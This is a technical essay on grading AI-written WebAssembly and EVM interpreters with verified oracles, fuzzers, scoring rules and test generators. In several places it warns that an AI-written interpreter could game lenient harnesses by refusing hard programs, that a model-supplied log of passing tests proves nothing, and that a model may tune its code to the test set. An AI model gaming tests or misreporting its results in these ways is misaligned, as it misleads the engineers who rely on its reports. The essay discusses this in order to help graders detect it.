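Replacing lists with arrays did not remove every delay. In April 2022, according to the Bytecode Alliance archive, Wasmtime's fuzzer timed out on a program that took the verified interpreter about a minute to run but seemed to take Wasmtime less than a second. A month later, *bump spec interpreter commit* (conrad-watt, 2022) changed how the interpreter handled operations on individual bits. This sped up three kinds of operation, including signed comparison, but left eight others with similar problems to be fixed later. Evidently, one badly implemented arithmetic instruction can still stall an oracle whose design is efficient.

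Trela's 2024 slides compare three oracles in Wasmtime's fuzzer. Wasmi is an interpreter in the language Rust with no correctness proof.

| Oracle | Tests completed | Slowest test |
|---|---|---|
| Official reference interpreter | 1,900,091 | 48 seconds |
| WasmRef-Isabelle | 2,740,908 | under 1 second |
| Wasmi, optimized build | 2,793,736 | under 1 second |

If the three runs lasted equally long, as the comparison implies, the fuzzer completed 44% more tests with WasmRef-Isabelle than with the reference interpreter, and only 2% fewer than with Wasmi. In raw speed, WasmRef-Isabelle was closer to a debug build of Wasmi, which the Rust compiler produces without its usual optimizations, than to an optimized build. The fuzzer also has to generate each program, compile it in Wasmtime and compare the results, so making the oracle faster would have gained little once it was no longer the bottleneck.

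The last column probably matters more to someone running a fuzzer, who would need a time limit to handle 48-second tests like KEVM's slowest. Long-running programs are more likely to reach unusual states, so discarding them can hide errors.

### What the proof guarantees, and what a crash means

The guarantee for the pure interpreter has two parts. In simplified notation, s is the global state, including memories and global variables, f holds the local variables, and p is the program. The arrow →* stands for any number of steps under WebAssembly's rules.

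```
if run(fuel, (s, f, p)) = (s′, values v),  then (s, f, p) →* (s′, f′, v) for some f′
if run(fuel, (s, f, p)) = (s′, trap),      then (s, f, p) →* (s′, f′, trap) for some f′
```

Whenever the interpreter returns values or traps, the rules allow that result. The second proof extends this guarantee to the monadic interpreter. Because s′ appears on both sides, the guarantee covers the final memory and global variables as well as the returned values, so a fuzzer can compare all of them.

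The guarantee does not cover crashes. Unlike a trap, which is a result, a crash means that the interpreter failed to produce one. Trela notes in the slides that the proof "says nothing about it not crashing". An interpreter that crashed on every program would satisfy both parts of the guarantee, because it would never return a result.

If an oracle for the toy machine crashed whenever a program divided the lowest integer by −1, every answer it returned would still be correct. But it would give no answer for program B, the only program in that example that exposed the faulty Go interpreter. A tester who skipped crashes without counting them could run millions of tests and never learn that the oracle had failed to check this case.

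A crash of the oracle is therefore evidence about the oracle, not about the interpreter under test. By the progress theorem, a valid program that has not finished always has a next step, so an oracle that stops partway through one without reaching a limit on time, memory or nested calls probably has a defect. The official test suite checks part of what the proof does not cover, because an interpreter that passes it has not crashed on those programs.

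### Building the missing guarantee into the types

Rao's thesis proposes an interpreter design that rules out this kind of crash. Building an ordinary verified interpreter takes three separate pieces of work: writing the interpreter, proving that its results follow the rules, and proving progress for the language. When the language gains an instruction, all three need more work. Rao's "progressful interpreter" combines them in one function with a very precise type.

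The method uses dependent types, which can refer to particular values and can require proofs as part of a function's input or output. The type of such an interpreter's single step is roughly this:

```
input:    a program, and a proof that it is valid
output:   either "finished",
          or a next program, and a proof that the rules allow this step
```

A progressful interpreter cannot return "crash" as a result. In an ordinary interpreter, the case for `add` needs a branch for a stack with fewer than two numbers, and that branch usually reports an error. In a progressful interpreter, the programmer must instead use the proof of validity to show that this branch can never run. Rocq rejects the function until the programmer has done this for every such branch. Once Rocq accepts it, the function itself is a proof of progress, so no separate proof is needed.

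Rao developed a progressful interpreter for WebAssembly 1.0 and then a version that represents the running program more efficiently. If such an interpreter were used as an oracle, a case its author forgot could no longer leave a valid program without a verdict. Some programs would still get no verdict, because a WebAssembly program can loop forever even if every step succeeds, and the extracted interpreter can run out of memory.

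*LeanWasm*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, takes a related approach in the proof assistant Lean. Its interpreter takes programs in an "intrinsically typed" representation, which can express only well-typed code, so it could never receive the ill-typed program `const 5, add`.

### How Wasmtime's fuzzer called the oracle

Connecting the oracle took fairly little code. At first the fuzzer could only load a module and run its first function. In September 2022, *fuzz* (abrown, 2022) added an interface for loading a module, calling a function by name, and reading the module's global variables and memories afterwards. Wasmtime's *diff_spec.rs*, the source file that links the two engines, shows the problems the developers still had to handle.

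The file first changes the program generator's settings so that the fuzzer doesn't produce programs the oracle can't run. It allows at most one memory and one table of function references. It switches off threads, exceptions, tail calls (calls that reuse the caller's stack space), 64-bit memories, reference types and the bulk memory instructions that copy or fill large areas at once, among other features. This avoids useless failures, but it also means that comparing Wasmtime with this oracle can't find bugs in those features.

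The two engines also store values differently. The file passes integers between them unchanged and passes floating-point numbers as integers with the same bits. For instance, the 32-bit value −0.0 is passed as the signed integer −2³¹, and the code on the other side reads those bits as −0.0 again. An ordinary conversion to an integer would give 0 and lose the sign. The file passes each vector as 16 separate bytes. It has no conversion for references to functions or objects, which fits with their being switched off in the generator.

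Signals caused a stranger problem. An operating system sends a program a signal when, for example, the program touches memory it doesn't own. Wasmtime uses signal handlers to catch some failures in WebAssembly programs and turn them into traps. The OCaml runtime, which the oracle needs, also installs signal handlers, and on some systems, including Linux on 64-bit PC processors, the two sets interfered. A signal that Wasmtime should have caught could then kill the whole fuzzer. Running Wasmtime second in every test avoids this. When the order isn't known in advance, the fuzzer can start the OCaml runtime once, before either engine runs anything.

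Errors got the least attention. The file classes one of them, the oracle's "call stack exhausted", as non-deterministic, presumably because each engine sets its own limit on nested calls. For other errors, the function that should check whether the two engines failed for the same reason contains only a note to implement it later. As written, the check would have accepted a memory error in Wasmtime paired with a division by zero in the oracle, or a trap in Wasmtime paired with an oracle crash. Anyone who reuses this link to grade another interpreter should implement that function first, because otherwise the check can report agreement even when the oracle gave no verdict.

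Wasmtime's developers may have since removed the verified oracle. One published copy of *oracles.rs*, the file that lists the fuzzer's oracles, has entries for Wasmi and for comparing Wasmtime with itself, but none for *diff_spec*.

### SpecTec and the features without a verified oracle

WebAssembly has grown since WasmRef-Isabelle appeared. *Wasm 2.0 Completed* (Rossberg, 2025) explains that the working groups had finished version 2.0 by early 2022, but that it became official only in December 2024. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added support for garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory that languages such as Java and Kotlin rely on.

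Writing every feature separately as rules, prose and interpreter code had become laborious, and the versions could disagree. In March 2025 the WebAssembly Community Group voted to adopt SpecTec, a language and toolset for writing the standard's rules once. According to a keynote abstract from ECOOP (2025), a programming-languages conference, the formal definitions and step-by-step prose both come from this single source. The tools can also derive an interpreter from it. Version 3.0 is the first edition of the standard produced this way (WebAssembly, 2025).

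An interpreter derived from SpecTec should stay up to date with the standard, because both come from the same source. Its users have to trust SpecTec to translate the rules correctly, much as KEVM's users have to trust K. Watt writes on his website that the project's ultimate goal is to generate reference implementations and mechanizations from that source as well. People would then no longer have to copy the definitions into Isabelle or Rocq by hand, but they would still have to write or repair the proofs about them.

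The recent update of WasmCert-Isabelle gives some idea of that work. WebAssembly 2.0 added fewer features than 3.0, but Kalkauskas still had to revise most of the mechanization, including the type soundness proof and the verified interpreter (*Updating WasmCert-Isabelle to WebAssembly 2.0*, 2025). The revised interpreter passes all of the official tests. It is separate from WasmRef-Isabelle, which covers version 1.0 and vector instructions. Kalkauskas was also looking for faster ways to represent memory in the updated interpreter without making the proofs much harder.

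| Feature | WasmRef-Isabelle (fast) | Updated WasmCert-Isabelle interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Vector instructions | yes | yes |
| Reference types and bulk memory instructions (2.0) | no | yes |
| Garbage collection, exceptions, tail calls, 64-bit memories (3.0) | no | no |

Rao extended the Rocq mechanization to version 2.0 "and beyond", and it too yields an interpreter that conforms to the standard. But none of these projects documents a verified interpreter for all of version 3.0. Threads, which are not part of version 3.0, also lack one. Wasmi doesn't fill all of these gaps, because Wasmtime's *diff_wasmi.rs* disables threads and exceptions for that oracle too.

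An engineer testing an AI-written interpreter for WebAssembly 1.0 can use an oracle that is both fast and verified. A verified oracle also exists for version 2.0, but it will probably run fewer tests in the same time. For exceptions or garbage collection, the engineer has to use the official reference interpreter or one derived from SpecTec. Both are more authoritative than another production engine, but neither has a machine-checked proof like WasmRef-Isabelle's.

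## How are two runs compared and turned into a grade?

For the toy machine, comparing two runs meant comparing two numbers. A run in a real language can also change memory, raise an error or fail to finish, and the language may allow several results. Two engineers can therefore test the same interpreter against the same oracle on the same programs and get different scores if they compare the runs differently.

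### The comparison, step by step

For each test program, the harness (the code that runs the tests) does roughly this:

```
1  Give the interpreter and the oracle the same program, input and starting state.
2  Run each under limits on time, memory and nested calls.
3  If the oracle crashed or reached a limit, record "no verdict" and stop.
4  Convert both results to one normal form: r (interpreter) and o (oracle).
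5  If r = o, record an agreement.
6  If r ≠ o but the language allows r, record a permitted difference.
7  Otherwise record a divergence, and note whether the interpreter
   refused the program or gave a wrong answer.
```

After the last program, the engineer groups the divergences by cause.

The starting state in step 1 includes settings such as the EVM's fee schedule, because a mismatch in these settings can look like an interpreter error.

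Step 4 removes differences of notation. If 32 bits are all ones, one program may print −1 and another 4294967295, and these should count as equal. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *When Specifications Meet Reality*, which compares how Ethereum clients answer requests for data. Clients written in different programming languages sometimes gave the same answer in different notation, and some fields, such as a node's public key, were bound to differ. The researchers used the specification and a language model to filter out these false alarms, and reported 72 bugs, about 90% of which developers confirmed or fixed.

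A normal form can also erase a real difference. Wasmtime's *diff_v8.rs* matches Wasmtime's traps with error messages from V8, Google's WebAssembly and JavaScript engine. It accepts the same two messages for an integer overflow and for a failed conversion from a floating-point number to an integer. The check would therefore pass if one engine reported an overflow and the other a failed conversion.

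### The Spec Hunt harness

Spec Hunt is a public contest, opened in July 2026, to find programs on which compiled code disagrees with solidity-lean, an executable semantics written in Lean. The semantics covers Solidity, the most popular language for Ethereum programs. A compiler called solc translates Solidity into EVM instructions. Paradigm, the investment firm behind the contest, published the rules as *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, which describes a harness that follows most of the steps above.

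An entrant submits one Solidity file. A comment in the file lists the contract to deploy, the function to call and the arguments, and it can also set stored data or facts about the current block. The harness copies all of this into both engines, writes the call itself and runs it on each side. It then converts both results to a normal form with entries such as `panic:17`, Solidity's code for an arithmetic overflow, and compares five observables by exact equality. Each of them can expose an error that the others miss:

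| Observable | Example of an error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Outcome (success, revert or panic) | The interpreter skips an overflow check and carries on |
| Return data | The call succeeds but returns the wrong number |
| Revert or panic data | The call fails, as it should, with the wrong error code |
| Events (log entries for outside programs) | The call returns the right number but logs nothing |
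| Final storage (the contract's permanent data) | The call returns the right number but overwrites the wrong entry |

The harness ignores gas, which makes sense for Solidity because two correct compilers can produce instructions that use different amounts of gas. Ignoring gas when testing an EVM interpreter would be a mistake because it would hide errors like the undercharged `ADD` in the earlier example. The rules also exclude programs whose results depend on gas, the compiled code or details of the environment such as block hashes.

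Entrants can describe the divergence they expect, but the verdict depends only on what the harness measures. This rule matters at least as much when a language model submits an interpreter with a log of passing tests. The log doesn't prove that the tests passed, so the engineer has to rerun them in a harness that the model did not write.

Spec Hunt is a contest to find faults in solidity-lean, the semantics Paradigm wants for Solidus, a verified compiler it plans to build. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, Solidity has no formal specification other than solc, so the contest treats the compiled program as correct and each confirmed divergence as a bug in solidity-lean. The same test, r = o, can also be used to find bugs in an interpreter. An engineer with a trustworthy semantics could replace the compiler with an AI-written Solidity interpreter,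 keep the five observables, and treat each divergence as a bug in the interpreter.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Robinson's *Break the Formal Semantics* divides the contest's divergences into two classes. In a "coverage gap", the semantics rejects a program that solc accepts. In a "soundness gap", it runs the program but produces a wrong result.

One entry on Paradigm's site reports a coverage gap for the line `return -1.5 * 2`. The entrant says that compiled code returns −3, while solidity-lean rejects the program but accepts `1.5 * 2`. *Submission a41c127e* (0xalpharush, 2026) reports a soundness gap involving a contract that inherits from another and refers by name to the parent's version of a piece of code. According to the entrant, compiled code runs the parent's version and returns 1, while solidity-lean runs the child's. Both entries were still awaiting review, so neither bug had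 been confirmed.

A grade for an AI-written interpreter should count refusals separately from wrong answers. A refusal shows the user that something is missing, but a wrong answer can go unnoticed for months. If the grade counts them equally, an unfinished interpreter looks as bad as one that gives wrong answers. If it leaves refusals out, an interpreter can raise its score by refusing anything difficult.

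### When two divergences have one cause

A single missing check can produce thousands of divergences, so Spec Hunt awards one point per cause. Two submissions are treated as having the same cause if one fix removes both divergences. After confirming a divergence, a review agent repairs solidity-lean, and Paradigm's harness runs all later submissions against the repaired version. If the harness can no longer reproduce a divergence because of an earlier fix, the submission counts as a duplicate.

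For example, danrobinson (2026), in *solidity-lean divergence*, submitted a contract that combined a known fault with a different operation and context. Earlier fixes had removed the cause, so the entry earned nothing. On one copy of the leaderboard, the top ten entrants had made 944 attempts and earned 252 points.

An engineer grading an interpreter can do the same by fixing the cause of one divergence, rerunning the other diverging tests and grouping those that no longer diverge. The engineer also needs to rerun the tests that agreed, because a fix can break them. The repair that made the toy interpreter trap on every division by −1 would have removed the original divergence but created many new ones.

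The count also depends on how people write the repairs. Someone who rewrites all the division code may remove two unrelated mistakes at once and count them as one. A program that triggers two mistakes will still diverge if only one is repaired. Some repairs also fail. The refusal reported by onlybejita (2026), in *state-var dynamic array literal initializer over-rejected*, was marked "needs review", a status for findings that the agent cannot classify confidently or whose fix breaks a proof that the agent cannot repair.

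### Results that may differ

Exact equality works for Spec Hunt partly because the rules exclude programs whose results may vary. WebAssembly testers must handle a few kinds of variation that the language permits.

In August 2022 Wasmtime's fuzzer reported a mismatch between Wasmtime and its oracle on a function that only took a square root. The input in the Bytecode Alliance archive is the most negative finite 64-bit floating-point number, which has no real square root, so the result is "not a number", or NaN. The two had returned different bit patterns for NaN, and both may well have been right, because WebAssembly allows two patterns here, which differ only in the sign bit. It can allow 2⁵² patterns for an operation on an unusual NaN.

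The result of `memory.grow`, the instruction that requests more memory, can vary too. It returns the old size if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Engines also limit nested calls differently, so one may exhaust its stack on a program that another completes.

A tester can remove such variation, accept every allowed result, or discard the affected programs. Any of these can hide an error.

**Making the run deterministic.** WebAssembly's *Profiles* defines a deterministic profile of the language, in which memory growth may still fail. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* explains how to get repeatable runs from the engine, for instance by replacing every NaN with one standard pattern and reserving a memory's maximum size before the program starts. These settings allow exact comparison, but the tests then exercise a configuration that users may never choose.

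Suppose the harness instead replaces the NaNs in both final results. WebAssembly's negation instruction must flip a NaN's sign bit and leave its other bits alone. An interpreter that returns the NaN unchanged is wrong, but after the replacement its result matches the correct one.

The replacement can also introduce an error. According to Mozilla's *Bug 1645795*, a build setting for more deterministic runs apparently caused Firefox's JavaScript engine to treat part of an ordinary number, 2⁵³, as a NaN. The engine standardized that part, which changed the number to 0.

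**Accepting any allowed result.** This follows the language most closely. For NaNs, the harness can check a rule about the bits instead of listing 2⁵² patterns. Memory growth takes more care because the returned value and the final memory belong together. If a program tries to add one page to a two-page memory, there are two correct outcomes:

```
returns  2,  and the memory now has 3 pages
returns −1,  and the memory still has 2 pages
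```

A harness that checks the returned value and the memory separately would also accept a return value of −1 with three pages of memory. Since a program can behave differently after a failed growth, ten attempts to grow memory can lead to up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) paths.

An interpreter that always returns −1 when a program requests more memory passes every such test. It may even technically conform to the standard, but no program could get more memory than it started with.

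WebAssembly's official test suite is similarly loose. It accepts any permitted answer for the "relaxed" vector instructions, whose results may vary between processors. *Feature and conformance status*, the documentation of a WebAssembly runtime in Erlang, lists the one answer the runtime should give for each kind of relaxed instruction. The project also has its own tests on inputs where the permitted answers differ. These would catch an accidental switch from one permitted answer to another, which the official suite would accept.

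Wasmtime's fuzzer discards a program when either engine fails in a way that may vary between engines, such as by overflowing the stack or allocating an oversized object (*engine.rs*). Running out of memory also used to cause false alarms. alexcrichton (2023) traced one to a test in which Wasmtime ran out of memory and Wasmi didn't, so their final memories had different lengths (*PR #6273 Fix differential fuzzing when Wasmtim*). The fuzzer now discards such tests.

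This rule makes sense for fuzzing a mature engine, where every false alarm wastes a developer's time, but it is too generous for grading. Wasmtime's comparison code abandons the test if either engine fails in a variable way, even if the other returned a value. It also treats any Wasmtime error that isn't a recognized trap as variable. If an AI-written interpreter took Wasmtime's place under this rule, it could return an unrecognized error for every difficult program and lose no marks.

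Stack exhaustion can hide a fault in how an interpreter handles tail calls. Tail calls reuse stack space, so a program can make a million of them in a row without running out. An interpreter that treats them as ordinary calls will exhaust its stack, and the discard rule will remove the programs that expose the mistake. The Erlang project tests for this mistake directly with a chain of a million tail calls. It also runs the same program with ordinary calls to confirm that this version exhausts the stack.

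Discarded tests should at least have a separate column. The Erlang project's harness skipped expected values it didn't recognize, along with any later values in the same assertion, and recorded a pass. Correcting this removed 116 assertions from the pass column. The project then extended the harness to check 109 of them properly, which exposed one real defect. The project also kept a list of failures that it attributed to unsupported features, and a review of that list found five ordinary bugs.

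### Timeouts

A timeout raises the same problems, and no finite wait can distinguish a slow program from one that never ends. Limiting the run by fuel (a limit on the number of steps) instead of clock time makes it repeatable, because the program stops at the same point however fast the computer is. But an interpreter and an oracle may count steps differently, so running out of fuel at different points is not a divergence.

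Two timeouts should not count as agreement, because the oracle may be slowly progressing towards a result while the interpreter repeats one instruction forever. If only the oracle times out, the test gives no verdict. If only the interpreter times out, the engineer should rerun it with a much longer limit. If the oracle needed only a few hundred steps, a second timeout is strong evidence of a fault. Discarding that program would hide errors that make a loop run forever when it should end.

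Dropping tests that time out also makes the remaining set easier, because it tends to remove the programs with the longest loops and deepest recursion.

### One run, four scores

Here is an invented example. An engineer runs an AI-written WebAssembly interpreter and an oracle on 10,000 generated programs:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 9,400 |
| Permitted difference | 200 |
| Oracle timeout | 350 |
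| Divergence | 50 |

The score depends on whether permitted differences pass and whether timeouts count in the total:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement only, out of all programs | 9,400 / 10,000 | 94.0% |
| Permitted differences pass, out of all programs | 9,600 / 10,000 | 96.0% |
| Exact agreement only, timeouts left out | 9,400 / 9,650 | 97.4% |
| Permitted differences pass, timeouts left out | 9,600 / 9,650 | 99.5% |

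The 94.0% figure is unfair because it penalizes the interpreter for 200 correct answers and for the oracle's slowness. The 99.5% figure is fairer, but it covers only the programs for which the oracle gave a verdict. Across all the programs, the interpreter's accuracy is between 96.0%, if it was wrong on all 350 programs without a verdict, and 99.5%, if it was right on all of them. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate a grade by their own rule.

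A figure labelled "success rate" may show developers whether a fuzzer is making good use of its inputs, rather than serve as a grade. An older release of Wasmtime's *differential.rs* prints such a figure after every thousand attempts, and it counts a program as a success even if the comparison stopped partway through.

Suppose three bugs cause the 50 divergences. A missing overflow check in signed division causes 46, a mishandled NaN causes 3, and a failure to zero new memory causes 1. Fixing only the division bug raises the score from 99.5% to 99.96%, although two of the three bugs remain. Fixing the other two instead leaves only one bug, but the score stays at about 99.5%.

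The score estimates how often programs from this generator expose an error. The number of causes better approximates the number of repairs still needed, but it includes only mistakes that some test has triggered. Neither figure measures how much harm an error could do. The memory fault appeared once in 10,000 programs, but it might matter most to users because new memory could contain another program's data.

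### What zero failures can establish

The engineer fixes all three causes and generates 10,000 new programs in the same way. The oracle gives 9,650 verdicts with no divergences, which limits how common any remaining errors can be.

Let p be the chance that a random program from this generator, among those on which the oracle finishes, shows a divergence. If the programs are independent, the chance that n of them show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

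```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n              since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

For n = 9,650 the bound is about 0.03%, or one program in 3,200. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower, because that probability would also depend on how good such interpreters usually are. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

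The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the tests. A random division exposes the faulty Go interpreter with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ if the generator picks operands uniformly, but with probability 1 in 25 if it picks them only from the five boundary values. A billion passing tests from the uniform generator would correctly show that failures are rare under that generator, but would provide almost no information about how often they occur under the other.

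The assertions in a hand-written conformance suite aren't a random sample of the programs that people will run, so no formula converts the number of passes into a failure rate. The Erlang runtime passes all 65,481 core assertions in WebAssembly's official suite, but that doesn't show that its failure rate is below 3/65,481, or about 0.005%. The suite may still be better evidence than random tests, because experts chose its cases to expose likely mistakes.

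Tests may also not be independent of each other. Wasmtime's fuzzer calls the functions in each generated module several times, and later calls can depend on memory that earlier ones changed, so a tester should count modules rather than calls. Programs are also not independent when a fuzzer builds them by altering earlier ones, though such fuzzers often find more bugs.

The formula also does not apply to tests that the interpreter's author has already used to revise the code. If a language model keeps revising its code after each failure until the original 10,000 programs produce none, zero failures was the condition for stopping, and the model may have adapted the code to those programs. The engineer has to draw new programs after the last revision, and draw another set if the model repairs a failure that they expose.

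## Where do the test programs come from, and how much of a language do they reach?

An oracle can check an interpreter only on the programs that someone runs. To expose the fault in the Go interpreter, a tester needs a program that divides the lowest integer by −1, which a person has to think of or a generator has to produce.

### Programs written by hand

People who write conformance suites choose by hand which likely mistakes to test for. This works well for single features, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features, so nobody can write a test for each combination.

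WebAssembly gained arrays and 128-bit vectors through separate extensions, and JavaScriptCore, the WebAssembly and JavaScript engine in WebKit, had a bug in how it combined them. Reading from a null reference, which points to no array, must trap, but JavaScriptCore crashed when the reference's type was an array of vectors. A person testing null references would probably try only an array of ordinary integers. Youn, Shin and Ryu found the bug with generated programs in *WEST* (2025).

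### Random programs

WebAssembly's validation would reject nearly all programs made of random instructions, so the widely used generator wasm-smith tracks the types on the stack as it builds a program. If the top two values are 32-bit integers, for example, it may add an `i32.add`.

This keeps the programs valid but makes some instructions very rare. `v128.bitselect` needs three vectors on top of the stack, which seldom happens by chance. Park, Kim and Yun, in *RGFUZZ* (2025), counted only 28 uses of it in 100,000 wasm-smith programs. Their generator, RGFuzz, writes each function backwards. If the function must return a vector, RGFuzz can choose `v128.bitselect` as the last instruction and then look for earlier instructions to supply its three operands. Most instructions return at most one value, so matching their results is much easier than matching their operands.

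Valid programs can still be poor tests. *WRTESTER* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a function generated by wasm-smith that jumps over most of its code and then returns two constants. An interpreter could mishandle every skipped instruction and still return the right answer. To expose an error, a program has to run the mishandled instruction, and the error has to affect an observable result.

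### Boundary values

Random operands cause a similar problem. Uniformly random 32-bit operands have a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of dividing −2³¹ by −1, so a billion divisions would hit that case about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ times on average.

Now suppose the generator draws each operand from a list of 16 boundary values half the time, and uniformly otherwise. If the list includes −2³¹ and −1, the chance becomes:

```
(1/2 × 1/16) × (1/2 × 1/16) = 1/32 × 1/32 = 1/1,024
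```

The calculation leaves out the uniform half because it adds almost nothing to the chance of a hit. About 3,070 divisions now give a 95% chance of at least one hit. Both operands are still drawn uniformly in a quarter of the tests, so the generator finds any other operand error at least a quarter as often as before. That loss is small compared with the gain for this error, which it finds 2⁵⁴ times as often.

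The list helps only if it contains the right values. RGFuzz's list for integers has 0, 1, −1, the lowest signed integer and the highest unsigned one, which is enough for the division error. But *LWDIFF* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one mode of WAMR, a WebAssembly runtime, treated the 64-bit numbers 2³² and 0 as equal because it stored them in 32-bit variables. Someone choosing boundary values for 32-bit arithmetic could easily leave out 2³². If the comparison used only the lower 32 bits, a billion uniformly random pairs of 64-bit numbers would have had roughly a one in five chance of exposing the bug.

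### Pieces of real programs

Real programs contain longer and more purposeful computations than random ones. *WASMaker* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2024) takes real programs apart and recombines the pieces. Their 2023 preprint describes the method in detail under the tool's earlier name, WRTester.

The tool cuts more than 8,000 WebAssembly binaries into fragments, each made of an instruction and the instructions that supply its operands, and discards duplicates that differ only in their constants. It then joins random fragments into new functions and repairs the resulting errors, for instance by renumbering variables so that their types match, or by writing a new function where a fragment calls a missing one. Finally, it mutates the program by moving constants towards the limits of their range, swapping instructions that have the same types, or replacing ordinary arithmetic with vector arithmetic.

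One of these programs had a 4 GiB memory and placed some data at address −79,158,787. WebAssembly addresses are unsigned, so this is 4,215,808,509, which lies inside the memory. Wasmtime treated the address as negative and rejected the valid program at compile time.

However, programs built this way tend to lack features that are rare in real code. In a 24-hour comparison, wasm-smith found four bugs that WRTester missed. Triggering one of them required a jump table with more than 30 targets, which real programs rarely contain.

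### Operands chosen by a solver

Symbolic execution replaces the guesswork about operands with algebra. The tool runs the description of an instruction on unknowns instead of numbers and collects the conditions that lead to each outcome. A constraint solver then looks for numbers that satisfy them. For the toy machine's `div`, it might produce:

| Condition | Operands found |
|---|---|
| b = 0 | 6 and 0 |
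| a = −2³¹ and b = −1 | −2³¹ and −1 |
| neither | 6 and 2 |

Three tests now cover the case that a billion uniformly random tests would almost certainly miss. An earlier tool, WADIFF, generates WebAssembly tests this way, but it handles one instruction at a time and doesn't cover loops or other control flow.

Someone also has to translate the specification into conditions that a solver can use. WADIFF's developers did this with hand-written patterns. LWDIFF uses GPT-4 to extract the conditions for 424 instructions from the English text of the WebAssembly specification. A solver picks the operands, and LWDIFF inserts each instruction into loops, branches and other positions where an engine might treat it differently. It also corrupts some files to test whether engines reject them.

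Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4's correctly formatted answers by hand and found that 88.4% of the validation rules for instructions were correct, but only 7 of 12 descriptions of module parts were. These mistakes matter less than they would in an oracle, because a misread condition can waste a test or leave one out but doesn't affect which result counts as correct. LWDIFF still found 31 bugs with the extracted rules, compared with 6 when it could only corrupt bytes. But if the same model wrote the interpreter and planned its tests, it might misread the same sentence both times and never generate the case that would expose the error.

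*OpDiffer* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in a similar way for Ethereum. It starts from Ethereum's Execution Layer Specification, which is written in Python. It combines the model with static analysis, which examines code without running it, to extract the definition of each instruction. It then generates short programs and varies their jumps and arguments.

One bug was in the power instruction, `EXP`, of an implementation called SealEVM. Under the specification, `EXP` returns only the remainder after dividing the power by 2²⁵⁶, so the result always fits in 256 bits. SealEVM left out this step and tried to compute the whole power. It could handle 2¹⁰, but it got stuck on powers like 3 to the 2²⁰⁰, which has nearly 10⁶⁰ digits.

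### Programs built from rules

RGFuzz also takes some of its tests from the optimization rules in Wasmtime's compiler. One rule replaces the bitwise expression "(x and y) or (not y)" with the shorter "x or (not y)". WebAssembly has no `not` instruction, so a program has to compute "not y" as "y xor −1". To trigger the rule, a generator has to produce four particular instructions in the right order with matching arguments. In 24 hours, neither wasm-smith nor another generator, Xsmith, produced such a program. RGFuzz derives the necessary WebAssembly instructions from the rule and generates them directly.

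This exposed a serious error in Wasmtime on RISC-V processors. A sequence of six instructions that should have returned the smaller of two numbers returned the larger. Wasmtime's optimizer recognized the sequence correctly, but a later stage of the compiler chose the wrong machine instruction.

On engines other than Wasmtime, the extracted rules made little difference to how much code the tests reached. They would probably help even less with a simple interpreter that runs one instruction at a time, because it has no such optimizations to test. An AI-written interpreter that combines common instruction sequences for speed would have such special cases, so its tester would need programs that target them.

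WEST, a tool by Youn and colleagues, generates test programs from the WebAssembly standard as written in SpecTec, the specification language used for version 3.0. It can start with an empty module and fill it in according to the grammar, checking each part against the validation rules. It can also start with a chosen instruction and add what that instruction needs. For `array.fill`, it adds four operands and a module that defines a suitable array type.

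WEST then runs the standard's own execution rules on the finished program and records the results as assertions. About 90% of the generated tests were valid. If an engineer removes a feature from the SpecTec rules, WEST stops generating programs that use it. This would suit an AI-written interpreter that supports only part of the language.

### What the generators were compared against

Of these five generators, only WEST has a formal semantics as its oracle.

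| Generator | Researchers | Oracle | Bugs found | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASMaker | Cao and colleagues | Majority of four WebAssembly runtimes | 33 | 25 |
| RGFuzz | Park and colleagues | Agreement among six engines, across processors and optimization levels | 22 (20 new) | 13, plus 2 duplicates |
| LWDIFF | Zhou and colleagues | Agreement among eight runtimes from four projects | 31 (25 new) | 31 |
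| WEST | Youn and colleagues | The standard's execution rules, run through SpecTec | 16 (12 new) | 11, plus 4 duplicates |
| OpDiffer | Ma and colleagues | Agreement among nine EVM implementations | 26 (all new) | 22 |

(WEST's figures come from the paper's results. Its discussion of possible errors gives 18 bugs, 13 of them confirmed.)

These counts can't be used to rank the generators because the experiments differed in duration and targets. LWDIFF's bugs come from a single day of testing, while Park and colleagues ran RGFuzz on and off for 15 months. In 24-hour comparisons, wasm-smith found 5 bugs in Cao and colleagues' experiment and 15 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which tested more runtimes.

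The LWDIFF results also show why a majority vote is a risky oracle. Five of the eight runtimes were modes of WAMR, and all five accepted a program with illegally encoded control flow, so a majority vote would have counted them as correct. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by investigating the differences themselves, which takes time.

An engineer can use one of these generators with a different oracle. For example, programs from wasm-smith can run on both an AI-written interpreter and WasmRef-Isabelle, as long as the generator avoids features that WasmRef-Isabelle lacks. WEST's assertions record only one result even where the language allows several, so Youn and colleagues filtered out failures that looked like permitted differences. They acknowledge that this may have removed real bugs.

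### Counting rules and conditions

Rule coverage is the share of a semantics' rules that a test set uses. Program A uses (const), (add) and (div), three of the toy machine's five rules. Program B adds (div-ov), and a third program that divides 1 by 0 adds (div-0), so together they cover all five. An executable semantics can record each rule it applies, which is how the KEVM team found that Ethereum's tests never used `DELEGATECALL`.

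The figure depends on how the authors of the semantics divided up the rules. WebAssembly has a single rule for both kinds of division trap, so a test that divides 1 by 0 covers it completely. The faulty Go interpreter passes that test, because it does check for zero. A tester should therefore also count side conditions, meaning the different ways in which the condition attached to a rule can be true or false. For signed division, these four pairs are a good start:

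| Division | Correct result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 / 0 | trap | No check for zero |
| −2³¹ / −1 | trap | No check for overflow |
| 6 / −1 | −6 | A trap on every division by −1 |
| −2³¹ / 2 | −2³⁰ | A trap on every division of −2³¹ |

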